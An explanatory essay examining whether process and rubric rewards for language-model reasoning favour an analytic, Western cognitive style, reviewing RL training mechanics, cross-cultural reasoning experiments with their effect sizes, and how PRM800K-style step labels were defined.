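# Do reward signals for step-by-step reasoning encode one culture's cognitive style?

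## What is being asked, and what would count as a yes?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to write from large amounts of text. Developers then train them further. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it produces more answers like the high-scoring ones. Much of this later training now concerns reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Scoring these steps means treating some ways of reasoning as better than others. Cultural psychologists have argued for more than two decades that people in different societies reason differently, with Westerners tending to take a problem apart and apply rules, while East Asians tend to start from context and relations. If they are right, training on these scores could teach models one culture's habits of thought as if they were good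 reasoning in general.

The closest published statement of the worry is in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025). They write that prompting models to reason in written steps favours linear, explicit inference and may discourage intuitive or associative styles. They offer this as a risk, and no published study appears to test the whole claim, that a culture's cognitive style shapes the grader and, through it, the trained model.

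### How a score changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Training changes the numbers inside the model, its parameters, and so changes the probabilities. The textbook by Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the method down to a product of two things:

change in θ ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(y | x)

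Here x is the question, y is the answer, θ is the model's parameters, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The gradient term, ∇ log π, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the answer more likely. Ψ is a number derived from the reward. A positive Ψ makes answers like this one more likely, and a negative Ψ makes them less likely. Usually, the model writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm computes Ψ by subtracting their average reward from the reward of each. An answer that scores 0.7 becomes more likely if the average is 0.6 and less likely if the average is 0.8. Ψ doesn't show which features of an answer earned the reward, so training tends to reinforce whatever the high-scoring answers have in common, including features that nobody meant to reward.

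A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes on the way to its answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish, and the model DeepSeek R1 writes a page of notes about bowls, verbs for swimming and how the poem might end before writing the poem. On harder problems, a trace can run to thousands of words. Lambert's glossary defines chain of thought as breaking a problem down step by step. The goldfish notes fit that definition loosely, since they drift from image to image.

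An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 writes its working and puts the result in a marked box. A short program then compares the result with 77 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A correct answer gets a 1 whether the model added carefully or guessed. The reward doesn't measure style, but it can still change it, because the update raises the probability of the whole text that led to the right answer. Any way of working that tends to accompany right answers therefore becomes more common.

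Process rewards are given to individual steps of the trace, and a process reward model (PRM) is trained to score those steps. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, present PRMs as a remedy for the coarseness of giving a long chain of reasoning a single verdict. People checked the steps by hand for the early training data, but much of the later data comes from automatic procedures. The labels are commonly "correct", "neutral" and "incorrect". Lambert points out that they describe whether a step is sound and need not show whether it brings the solution closer.

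A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted. One that Lambert reprints is for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It contains hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and softer principles (well-organised, engaging prose). The grader is typically a model judge, meaning a language model with instructions to mark the answer. According to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the usual practice is to combine the marks into one score for the whole response, though that paper's own method scores each step. Rubrics extend training to questions that no answer checker can settle, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes. ("Holistic" in that title is a marking term for a single overall grade and has nothing to do with holistic cognition.)

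The answer depends largely on what the reward criteria cover. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) separates criteria for facts from criteria for the reasoning process. An answer that meets all the factual criteria gets full reward however the model reached it, and the process criteria count only when the answer misses a factual one. This leaves little room to reward one reasoning style over another among answers that get the facts right.

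### Two styles and one question

*Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001) contrasts analytic and holistic cognition. Analytic thinkers consider an object apart from its surroundings, categorize it by its attributes, and explain its behavior by rules about the category. They rely on formal logic and avoid contradiction. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole field and explain events by the relations between a thing and its setting. They draw more on experience than on abstract logic, and their reasoning is dialectical, meaning that they expect change and look for truth on both sides of an apparent contradiction. The paper gives an example from antiquity, in which Aristotle explained a stone's fall by a property of the stone, its "gravity", while Chinese thinkers saw events as the result of a field of forces. It reports a similar contrast between modern Westerners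 and East Asians, based on experiments with a mixed replication record.

Both styles turn up in ordinary advice. Suppose that a teacher asks why a good student's marks have fallen, and two colleagues who know the same facts reply. One writes:

> There are four possible causes. The most important is probably lack of sleep. Since her mother began working nights, she has been putting her brother to bed, starting homework late and getting six hours of sleep, and her worst marks are in morning tests. Chemistry got harder in November, but her classmates' marks held up, so that can't be the only cause. Her closest friend changed schools and she has dropped out of the study group, which may explain the late homework. Loss of interest is unlikely, because she still reads ahead in history. I would start by finding someone else to put her brother to bed.

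The other writes:

> Her mother works nights now, so she puts her brother to bed, starts homework late, sleeps six hours and arrives tired for morning tests. Her closest friend, who would have taken her to the study group, has changed schools, so she had nobody to work with when chemistry got harder in November. Her classmates still had each other, and their marks held up. Now she hands in homework late and falls further behind. She still reads ahead in history, so she hasn't lost interest. I would start by finding someone else to put her brother to bed.

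Both colleagues give the same facts and advice. The first separates the causes, tests each against a comparison and ranks them. The second thinks the lost friend matters because of the hard chemistry and the late evenings, and that a ranking would miss this. Readers who prefer the first answer will complain that the second leaves out how much each cause contributes, and those who prefer the second will reply that the causes can't be separated. A rubric that rewards an answer because it "identifies distinct causes and assesses the weight of each" favours the first, while "explains how the circumstances reinforce one another" favours the second.

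Discussions of reasoning style often conflate four things that this pair of answers helps to separate. Two of them are *analytic cognition*, which is explaining by categories and rules, and *decomposition*, which is splitting a problem into parts and solving them separately. The first answer has both. A colleague who said only "this is sleep deprivation, and sleep deprivation lowers marks" would be applying a rule to a category without splitting anything. Someone with a thoroughly holistic view of the family might still decompose the problem by looking into home and school on separate days.

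*Explicitness in words* is how much of the reasoning is written down. Both answers are explicit. A chess master who applies a rule and names the move without comment is analytic but not explicit. *Formal notation* means equations, symbols or code, and neither answer has any. Notation works as well for relations as for separate parts. For example, an ecologist's equations for foxes and rabbits, in which each population's growth depends on the other's size, are formal but describe only mutual influence. A grader that rewards long written reasoning or neat equations therefore need not be rewarding analytic cognition, and applying evidence about one of the four to the others requires an argument.

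### The style gap

The preference at issue can be written as a single number:

style gap = E[R(x, A)] − E[R(x, H)], where A and H are of equal quality

R is the grader's score, x is the question, A and H are an analytic and a holistic answer to it, and E is the average over many such questions and answers. If a grader gives analytic answers 0.70 on average and equally good holistic ones 0.60, the gap is 0.10. A gap of zero means no preference on average, and a negative gap means a preference for holistic answers. Gaps of +0.2 on physics and −0.2 on family advice would cancel out in the average, so each kind of question needs its own figure.

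Even a small gap can matter, because training rewards each answer relative to the average. If eight equally good answers to one question are split evenly between the two styles and get the scores just given, the average is 0.65, so each analytic answer gets +0.05 and each holistic one −0.05. If a share p of the answers is analytic and the gap is G, analytic answers get (1 − p)G and holistic ones −pG. As holistic answers become rare, the penalty on each approaches the full gap. On any one question, real differences in quality may outweigh a gap of 0.10. But quality differences unrelated to style average out over many questions, leaving the gap.

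The hard part of the definition is "equal quality". The formula is a version of one in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which defines an attribute's effect on a reward as the expected change in score when that attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. *RATE* shows why it isn't enough to compare the average scores of answers with and without the attribute. If the negative reviews in a collection also have more typos, a grader that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negativity. Having a language model rewrite each answer to change the attribute creates another problem, because the model also changes other things, often correcting the typos. *RATE* therefore has the model rewrite each answer and then rewrite the result back, and compares the two rewritten versions, so that the incidental corrections appear in both and cancel.

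The proof that this works assumes that the incidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewriting, which looks doubtful for cognitive style. A rewriter must cut the links between the friend, the chemistry and the evenings to turn the second colleague's answer into the first's, and must add them to go the other way. Those links are claims about the student, so the rewriting changes content as well as style. There may be no pair of answers that differ only in style. If so, a study can only approximate the style gap, and it should state how the answers differ in content.

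The answer also depends on who judges quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as list formatting, and compared the choices of reward models and model judges with the majority of three human judges. The models chose the list-formatted version in 89.5% of cases. Human judgement is a reasonable baseline for testing whether models depart from people, but a poor one for testing whether they share a convention. In a sample of the reward models' training data, where only one of two answers was structured, annotators had picked that one 65.5% of the time. Structure was also the feature on which the reward models disagreed least with the human judges, in about 15% of cases. List formatting isn't analytic cognition, and the second colleague's answer could also be written as bullet points. But if a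 grader learned in training the same conventions that the judges learned at school, they could agree perfectly and the style gap could still be large.

Literary studies offer a partial solution. In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) distinguish agreeing with an interpretation from judging it well supported. They use a Karen Blixen story that likens an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One scholar may read the image as a sign of her approaching death and another as gentle comedy, and each can grant that the other's reading accounts for the text. They propose that experts judge errors, strength of support and plausibility separately. Raters from two traditions could judge the student's case the same way, and a pair would count as equal only if both groups rated its two members equally on errors and support. Hershcovich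 and colleagues warn that the reliability of such judgements still needs testing and that translating a rubric can change what it measures.

Equal quality is easiest to establish in subjects like mathematics, where a checker can confirm that two solutions reach the right answer. But problems with checkable answers can usually be settled by rules, and a preference for analytic work on those problems may simply reflect good grading. Culture is therefore least likely to explain the preference there.

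### Four links

For the answer to the title question to be yes, four things have to be true.

1. Cultures differ in cognitive style. People with comparable schooling but different backgrounds would have to explain the same things differently, reliably enough for "one culture's style" to mean something.
2. Graders prefer one style at equal quality. The style gap would have to be clearly above zero on pairs that raters from more than one tradition had judged level.
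3. The preference comes from cultural convention and not from what the task requires. The best sign would be graders from different cultures showing different gaps on the same pairs. A gap that persisted where the holistic answer served the asker just as well would be weaker evidence, because it could also come from a habit with no cultural origin, such as a liking for whatever is quick to mark.
4. Training passes the preference on. A model trained with the grader would have to become more analytic than an otherwise identical model trained with a reward that has no style gap.

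Each link can fail separately, with different implications. If the first fails, a grader might still be biased towards a style, but that style wouldn't belong to a particular culture. If the second fails, there is no preference to explain. If only the third fails, the analytic answer may score well because the problem calls for analysis, or the grader may have a bias that isn't cultural. If only the fourth fails, the bias distorts test scores and rankings but doesn't change how the models reason.

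## How good is the evidence that cultures differ in how people reason?

Psychologists have looked for cultural differences in how people sort words, judge arguments, explain crimes and pick out small shapes inside large ones. Because a grader reads arguments, how people judge and give reasons matters more here than how they perceive shapes. But the best-known experiments on reasoning are more than twenty years old and mostly small, and much of the more careful recent work is about perception.

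### Where a difference might come from

Nisbett and colleagues propose that social life directs people's attention to some things and away from others. What people attend to shapes their beliefs about causes, which shape their ideas about how to find things out, and these ideas favour some mental habits over others. They also propose that social life affects reasoning directly, because people who argue in public practise spotting contradictions, while those who must avoid open quarrels practise finding something right on each side.

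The historical case rests on ancient Greece and China. Ordinary Greeks debated in the marketplace and the assembly and could challenge a king. Chinese life centred on obligations, such as those between parent and child or emperor and subject, and contradicting someone risked making an enemy. The historians whom Nisbett and colleagues cite see a matching contrast in scholarship. Greeks excelled at geometry, where proofs depend on formal logic and the idea of contradiction. The Chinese advanced much further in algebra and arithmetic than in geometry, and they correctly explained the tides. Western doctors adopted surgery early, treating one faulty part, while Chinese doctors tried to restore the balance of the whole body.

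This history makes the theory plausible but doesn't test it, and the ancient contrast has exceptions. Chinese philosophers debated one another between about 600 and 200 BC, the Mohist school worked on logic for part of that time, and India also had a strong logical tradition. Even if the ancient contrast is right, more than two thousand years separate it from today's students. Experiments can, however, check Nisbett and colleagues' claim that many of the modern differences are "quantitatively very large".

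### When a rule and an intuition disagree

Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues (2002), in *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning*, designed four experiments around conflicts between formal rules and intuition. For example, the Pope is a bachelor by definition, since he is an unmarried adult man, but he is nothing like the bachelors most people know. The researchers expected European Americans to side with the rule more often than East Asians in such conflicts. They expected no difference where rule and intuition agreed, or where only one of them applied.

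In one experiment, 150 students at the University of Michigan learned to sort cartoon animals into those from Venus and those from Saturn. About half memorised a rule that an animal came from Venus if it had at least three of five features, such as a curly tail or webbed feet. The others learned from examples, without a rule. The students then sorted new animals, half of which closely resembled a familiar animal from the other planet. Among the students with the rule, East Asians made more mistakes on these misleading animals than European Americans or Asian Americans did. Among those who had learned from examples, the groups did equally well. The experiment included only 28 East Asians, divided between the two conditions.

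Another experiment showed 157 European American, Asian American and East Asian students two sets of drawings, for example of flowers, and asked them about a new flower. A single feature, such as stem length, perfectly separated the sets. The new flower matched one set on that feature but looked more like the other overall. When asked which set the flower "belongs to", students from all three backgrounds mostly followed the single feature, contrary to the prediction. When asked which set it was "most similar to", European Americans followed the single feature 69% of the time, Asian Americans 46% and East Asians 41%. A small change in wording therefore determined whether a large cultural difference appeared, but only 18 students from each background were asked the similarity question.

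In the other two experiments, participants judged arguments, which is closer to what a grader does. In one, 92 European Americans, 74 Asian Americans and 93 Koreans in Seoul rated how convincing they found arguments such as "All birds have ulnar arteries, therefore all eagles have ulnar arteries." Some of the arguments had penguins in place of eagles, which makes them no weaker logically, since penguins are birds too. Koreans found arguments about typical examples like eagles clearly more convincing than arguments about atypical ones like penguins. European Americans rated the two kinds about equally when they had seen only one kind. Once they had seen both, they favored the typical examples as much as the Koreans did.

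The last experiment asked 87 European Americans and 99 Koreans whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. An argument such as "All mammals can fly, whales are mammals, therefore whales can fly" is valid although its conclusion is absurd. People everywhere tend to reject such arguments, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. The Koreans showed more belief bias than the Americans on valid arguments. Norenzayan and colleagues had predicted the same difference on invalid arguments but didn't find it. They suggest that Koreans found the believable conclusions less believable than the Americans did. Separate ratings support this explanation, but the researchers came up with it after seeing the result.

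They also gave everyone abstract versions of the same arguments, with letters and unfamiliar words in place of whales. Each group's score was the percentage of valid arguments it accepted minus the percentage of invalid ones it accepted. The Americans scored 45.1 and the Koreans 48.5, which is not a reliable difference. Koreans could therefore follow the logic as well as Americans, but they were less inclined to set aside what they knew about the world.

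The difference between ability and inclination matters for graders. If students in Seoul were worse at logic, a grader would often be right to mark their arguments down. If they can apply the rule but give more weight to how plausible the conclusion is, the right mark depends on the task. Belief bias is a mistake when the task is only to judge validity, as it was here. But Norenzayan and colleagues point out that many everyday rules hold only part of the time. In earlier experiments on sorting animals, people who relied on remembered examples did better than people who stuck to an unreliable rule. They add that analytic thinkers are quicker to blame a person's character for behaviour that the situation explains, and that holistic thinkers are more prone to feel they knew the outcome all along.

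The four experiments are suggestive but not strong evidence that cultures differ in how people reason. At least three of the predicted differences didn't appear: in answers to the "belongs to" question, in belief bias on invalid arguments, and in how much the misleading animals slowed people down. Two of the differences that did appear barely reached statistical significance. Norenzayan and colleagues advise caution about each result and base their conclusion on the agreement between four very different tasks. But that agreement is between group averages, so it can't show whether the same people lean towards intuition in all four tasks.

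*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments, including one from this set, in 36 countries. About half of the original effects reappeared. According to its abstract, results varied little between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and samples from elsewhere. This is a reason to doubt that culture changes most psychological findings. It is weaker evidence about cognitive style, because most of the experiments tested other things and the samples from elsewhere covered much more than East Asia.

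### Monkeys, pandas and bananas

In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) asked 43 European Americans and 131 Chinese students at the University of Michigan, and 119 students in Beijing, which two words in a set of three belonged together. Given monkey, panda and banana, a person could pair monkey and panda by category, because both are animals, or monkey and banana by relation, because monkeys eat bananas. Each person's score was the number of relational pairings minus the number of category pairings, and could range from −10 to +10.

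European Americans clearly preferred categories. None of the Chinese groups did, and most of them clearly preferred relations. The difference remained when everyone took the test in English in the United States, so translation can't explain all of it. But the language of the test strongly affected some Chinese students' answers. Mainland students in Michigan averaged 4.6 when they took the test in Chinese and slightly below zero when they took it in English. In Beijing, the averages were 3.2 and 1.6. Students from Hong Kong and Singapore gave much the same answers in both languages.

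Ji and colleagues ran a second experiment because the word sets in the first offered more relational pairings than category pairings, and because the Chinese groups in Michigan differed in age and education. In the second, 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong took balanced tests in both languages, about two weeks apart. The test language again affected the answers in Beijing but not in Hong Kong. If Chinese grammar or script produced relational thinking, it should have affected both groups. Ji and colleagues think the age and setting in which people learn English are more likely causes. Children in Hong Kong grow up with both languages, while mainland students learn English later, in school, and may associate it with Western ways of thinking.

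Participants in these experiments also wrote why they made each pairing, and their reasons followed the same pattern as their choices. In Michigan, mainland Chinese students gave mostly relational reasons in Chinese ("monkeys eat bananas"), while their reasons in English leaned slightly towards categories. These one-line reasons are among the few examples in this literature of people putting their reasoning into words.

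Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) published their plan in advance, then repeated the task online with a much larger sample of 3,535 people. In *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples*, they report that the basic difference replicated. This makes grouping by relation or category one of the better-supported cultural differences.

It is less clear what the task measures. Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues, in *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, gave 84 such sets to 70 Americans, 44 northern Italians and 44 southern Italians. Each person saw half of the sets as words and half as pictures. Southern Italians chose the relational match more often than northerners, with odds about 1.7 times as high. For Italians, though, switching from pictures to words lowered the odds of a relational choice by about 40%, a shift of the same size in the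 other direction. (That estimate is less certain, and the Americans showed no reliable effect.)

Carstensen and colleagues also measured consistency, using a coefficient that is 0 when answers have nothing in common and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement between people about a given set was above 0.9, so nearly everyone treated some sets as relational and others as categorical. Each person's consistency across sets was only about 0.3. Someone who puts the cow with the grass may well put the carrot with the peas instead of with the rabbit, so it is hard to call that person a relational thinker.

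### Contradictions and causes

The part of the theory closest to written argument concerns contradiction. A person who seeks the middle way will write a different essay from one who thinks one side must be wrong, and a grader could easily reward one essay over the other. Peng and Nisbett (1999), in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, gave Chinese and American students proverbs, everyday conflicts and pairs of research findings that seemed to clash. Čeněk (2025), in *Cross-cultural similarities and differences in perception of tasks of varying complexity*, summarises the results: Chinese participants more readily accepted seemingly contradictory statements and looked for a compromise. Americans who read two clashing claims tended to take sides.

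Neither response was always better. Norenzayan and colleagues describe cases in which Americans tried so hard to be consistent that their judgements became incoherent. East Asians avoided this error but made logical errors when they tried to reconcile opposing views.

Later results cast doubt on the difference itself. In *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, Mercier, Zhang and colleagues (2015) revisited two of Peng and Nisbett's experiments and added a new one, with Chinese and French participants. The two groups behaved similarly. The theory is about Westerners in general, so it should apply to the French, although French and American students may differ. The claim that East Asians tolerate contradiction therefore has weaker support than the claim about grouping words, although it would matter more for how people write.

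The evidence on how people explain behaviour is more qualified. In a study by Morris and Peng that Čeněk reviews, Americans explained social events by the character of the people involved, while Chinese participants put more weight on the circumstances. Miyamoto and Kitayama, whom he also reviews, found that such differences depend on the behaviour. Japanese participants were less likely than Americans to treat behaviour as a sign of what a person thought when that person had little choice about what to do, but the two groups' explanations were more alike when the behaviour clearly revealed the person's attitude. These results are consistent with both groups being able to use both kinds of explanation but differing in which they try first.

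### Beyond East and West

If analytic thinking were peculiar to the West, societies outside East Asia should differ from the West too, though not necessarily in the same way. Early fieldwork seemed to show such differences. A researcher told a Kpelle man in West Africa that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. The man replied that he didn't know Mr Smith and had never seen him. Researchers heard similar answers from Uzbek farmers and from Maya in Mexico. But these interviews can't separate the effects of culture from those of schooling, because some participants couldn't read, and school is where most people learn to answer questions about hypothetical people.

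Ross, Medin and colleagues (2003) made a better comparison in *Cultural and Experiential Differences in the Development of Folkbiological Induction*. They studied children in the United States, including rural children of the Menominee, a Native American people in Wisconsin, and rural and urban children from the majority culture. They told each child that one living thing had an unfamiliar property and asked which others were likely to share it. A child who reasons by category extends the property from one animal to similar animals. A child who reasons ecologically might extend it from bees to bears, because bears eat honey. Menominee children of all ages and older rural children from the majority culture reasoned ecologically, but the urban children did not.

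This group reasons relationally but has no connection to Confucius or the Tao, which suggests that the ancient history isn't needed to explain relational reasoning. But some of the rural majority children reasoned in the same way, so living close to plants and animals must account for part of the effect. "Western" is too broad a label for either the urban or the rural children, just as "Italian" is too broad for the people Carstensen and colleagues studied.

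### One style or many habits?

Calling these differences a cognitive style implies that people who group things by relation also notice backgrounds, distrust rules and tolerate contradiction. Researchers can test this by giving each person several tasks and calculating the correlations between scores, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they match perfectly.

Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023), in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, measured cognitive style with six instruments in 392 Czech participants, after publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses. They dropped a questionnaire on which people rated their own thinking from the later comparisons because answers to its items were too inconsistent with one another. They also dropped a line-drawing test, partly because scores on half of it overlapped with a measure of intelligence.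 The other four instruments used shapes or large figures built from small ones. In a typical item, participants see a big number made of small copies of another number and have to identify either the big one or the small one. Identifying the big number quickly counts as holistic, and identifying the small one quickly counts as analytic.

The correlation averaged 0.09 between different tests meant to measure the same style, and 0.11 between tests of opposite styles. If the tests shared an underlying style, the first figure should have been much higher than the second. Unreliable tests can hide a real relationship, and several of these gave only moderately similar scores when people retook them some weeks later. But correcting for this would raise the 0.09 to about 0.2 at most. The tests appear to measure separate things, which is what "independent manifests" in the title refers to. *Cultural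 variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns* (2020), which compared Czech and Taiwanese students, likewise found no relationship between scores on figures of this kind and how long people looked at the objects or the backgrounds of photographs.

Low correlations between habits within one country don't rule out differences between countries. Within a country, people's height has little to do with which language they speak at home, but Dutch and Japanese people differ on average in both. In the same way, Americans and Koreans might differ on ten unrelated habits. But at least for these tests, the low correlations mean that researchers can't infer one habit from another, such as how a country's people argue from their results on embedded shapes.

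A comparison between countries also counts against the simple version of the theory. Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries*, gave three perceptual tasks to 993 university students, again with a published plan. The tasks used large figures made of small ones and simple shapes hidden inside complex ones, and the researchers modelled reaction times to separate people's styles from their general speed. Countries differed, but not as the theory predicts. Those thought to be analytic or holistic didn't consistently show the expected style, and individualism, which the theory connects with analytic thinking, was associated with both styles.

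This result is a serious problem for the idea that culture shapes attention and attention shapes everything else, but it is less of a problem for claims about reasoning. Finding a hidden triangle requires no premises, explanations or conclusions, and someone slow at it could still argue strictly by rules. The test is also limited because Taiwan was the only East Asian country, in the usual sense, and the sample did not include the United States, mainland China, Japan or South Korea, where most of the original findings come from.

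The evidence from eye movements is more mixed. Čeněk's thesis brings together eight studies and data from more than 4,000 people. He concludes that East Asian viewers look at backgrounds relatively more than several other groups, though this depends on the measure. But when Čeněk, Halámková and colleagues (2025) compared seven samples, they found the most analytic viewers in Ghana and Türkiye, where they had expected moderate results. Those two samples don't fit on a scale that runs from the West to East Asia.

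Attempts to replicate several tasks at once have partly succeeded. *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication* (2021) tested American and Chinese university students and found few of the expected differences. However, it recruited friends and acquaintances of other participants, which isn't a careful way to sample. *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* (2024) tested a wider range of abilities, including grouping words and explaining a crime. Five tasks showed clear differences between the two countries, five showed none, and two showed small differences in the opposite direction.

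### A habit or a response to a cue?

A change of language was enough to change the answers of the mainland students in Michigan, which suggests that reasoning style may vary with the situation, although this section has so far treated it as a stable trait. In *Connecting and Separating Mind-Sets*, Oyserman, Sorensen and colleagues (2009) argue that people in every society can think in terms of either separateness or connection, and that societies differ in how often everyday situations bring each to mind. Laboratory cues can do the same. For example, participants may circle every "I" and "me" in a text to bring separateness to mind, or every "we" and "us" to bring connection to mind. Across eight experiments with participants from Hong Kong, Korea, Norway and the United States, the average effect was d = 0.34, and it was similar in East and West.

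Here d is the difference between two group averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. A d of 0.34 means that the averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the curves cross halfway between the averages, 0.17 standard deviations from each. The overlap is the area under both curves at once, and it consists of two equal tails:

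overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2) = 2 × Φ(−0.17) = 2 × 0.4325 ≈ 0.865

Φ(−0.17) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than 0.17 standard deviations below its average. Doubling that share gives the overlap between the two groups' curves, which is 86.5%. If one person were picked at random from each group, the two would fall in the expected order about six times in ten, compared with five by chance.

A standard conversion, d = √(F × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)), puts the language effect that Ji and colleagues found on the same scale. F is their test statistic, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The difference between the Chinese and English tests was about d = 0.98 for mainland and Taiwanese students in Michigan and about 0.42 in Beijing. Both are larger than the average effect of Oyserman's cues. The Michigan figure is also larger than the gap of about 0.60 between European Americans and these same Chinese students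 when both groups took the test in English.

The evidence that cultural cues affect reasoning also has a replication problem. In an influential set of experiments, researchers showed people in Hong Kong symbols of Chinese or Western culture and found that their thinking shifted to match. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (2025), an account of newer research, extends the idea to the mainland. But other researchers ran six experiments in Hong Kong, varying the language and the type of participant, and consistently failed to reproduce the shift in how people explain behaviour. The language of a test seems to influence reasoning more reliably than a picture of a famous landmark, perhaps because people use the language throughout the task and see the picture only once.

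### How large are the differences, and in whom?

The same conversion gives effect sizes for most of the reasoning experiments. The word-grouping figures below come from Ji and colleagues, and the others come from Norenzayan and colleagues. The similarity figure is an estimate based on the reported averages and test statistics.

| What people did | Groups compared | d | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
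| Judged abstract arguments | 87 European Americans, 99 Koreans | below 0.15 | above 94% |
| Let belief sway them on valid arguments | 87 European Americans, 99 Koreans | 0.31 | 88% |
| Let typical examples sway them | 92 European Americans, 93 Koreans | 0.48 | 81% |
| Grouped words, tested in English | 43 European Americans, 28 mainland and Taiwanese Chinese | 0.60 | 77% |
| Grouped words, tested in English | 43 European Americans, 34 Hong Kong and Singapore Chinese | 0.70 | 73% |
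| Judged similarity by a single feature | 18 European Americans, 18 East Asians | 1.4 | 49% |

Only the difference in the last row can be called "very large", and with 18 people in each group, its true size could easily be half that. Differences found in small published experiments also tend to shrink when the experiments are repeated, because journals have preferred striking results. Differences of 0.3 to 0.7 are still large enough to affect what counts as a natural answer in a classroom, but too small to predict how a particular student will reason.

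In the table, the gap between cultures is close to zero when people apply logic to letters, and it grows as the task leaves more room for choice. Grouping a monkey with a banana, for example, is neither right nor wrong. For the argument about graders, this means cultural differences between people are likely to be smallest in formal problems and largest in open questions, such as why a student's marks have fallen.

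Nearly all the participants in these experiments were university students. The best-supported differences are between Americans and people from China or Korea, in which approach they prefer when several would work. The evidence doesn't support the idea that Westerners share one analytic style or that everyone else shares a holistic one. The argument's first step therefore holds only in the narrow sense that some groups of educated people differ moderately, on average, in some preferences. The language or wording of a question can shift those preferences by a similar amount.

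That form still allows a grader to favour one group's habits. But a researcher measuring the style gap can't assume that a rater from Beijing is holistic and a rater from Chicago analytic. They would have to measure each rater's preferences directly, in the language of the answers, with tasks that involve explanation. Most of the experiments here asked people to circle "yes", press a key or pick a pair of words, so they provide little evidence about how the same people would write several paragraphs of reasoning, which is what reasoning graders score.

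## What does a step-by-step grader require of a piece of reasoning?

The developers of a process reward model (PRM) must decide where each step ends, what makes a step good, and how to combine the step scores into one. Most developers made these decisions with mathematics in mind, and some of the decisions suit a calculation much better than an explanation of why a student's marks are falling.

### Where one step ends

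In most of this work, a step is a line of text. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of rewards for steps and rewards for answers, using school arithmetic. In one problem, a glee club and a football team order pizzas and eat most of them. The model's solution has six lines, each of which counts as a step. The first calculates the football team's order, and the second calculates the total order.

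In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder problems. Before any grading began, they trained the model that wrote the solutions, a version of GPT-4, to start a new line for each step. This training was meant to teach only the layout. The model had to adopt the grader's format because a solution written as one connected paragraph would have counted as a single step.

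Alibaba's Qwen team split solutions into steps at blank lines, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Some newer methods set step boundaries more flexibly. *StepWiser* (2025) divides a trace into coherent chunks, and Zheng and colleagues describe a method that adjusts the size of each step to the model's confidence.

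### What the labellers looked for

Labellers for Uesato and colleagues saw the problem, a correct reference solution and the model's attempt. They marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

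Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions, in a dataset called PRM800K. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context, easy to verify and made progress towards the solution. A step that met every condition except progress was neutral, and any other step was negative. The labellers knew the final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one path. This leaves more room for an unfamiliar approach than the earlier design did.

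In an annotated example that OpenAI published with the data, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The solution first restates the goal, which earns 0, the neutral label. It then proposes factoring both numbers into primes and looking for the common ones. This is a clear case of decomposition, but it earns the same 0 as restating the goal. The next step factors 200,000 incorrectly and earns −1.

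OpenAI also released its instructions to labellers. Those for the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, call steps "great", "okay" or "bad". A great step is correct, quick to check, appropriate and insightful. An insightful step is one "a smart human might try", even if it leads nowhere. A step is bad if a labeller needs pencil and paper to check it, because its writer hasn't explained it well enough. Non sequiturs, off-topic remarks and steps that send the solution in circles are bad too.

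The pencil-and-paper rule rewards explicitness rather than analytic cognition as such, since an expert who jumps to a correct result loses marks. The test of insight is more open to cultural influence because labellers had to use their own sense of what a smart person would try, which they presumably learned partly at school.

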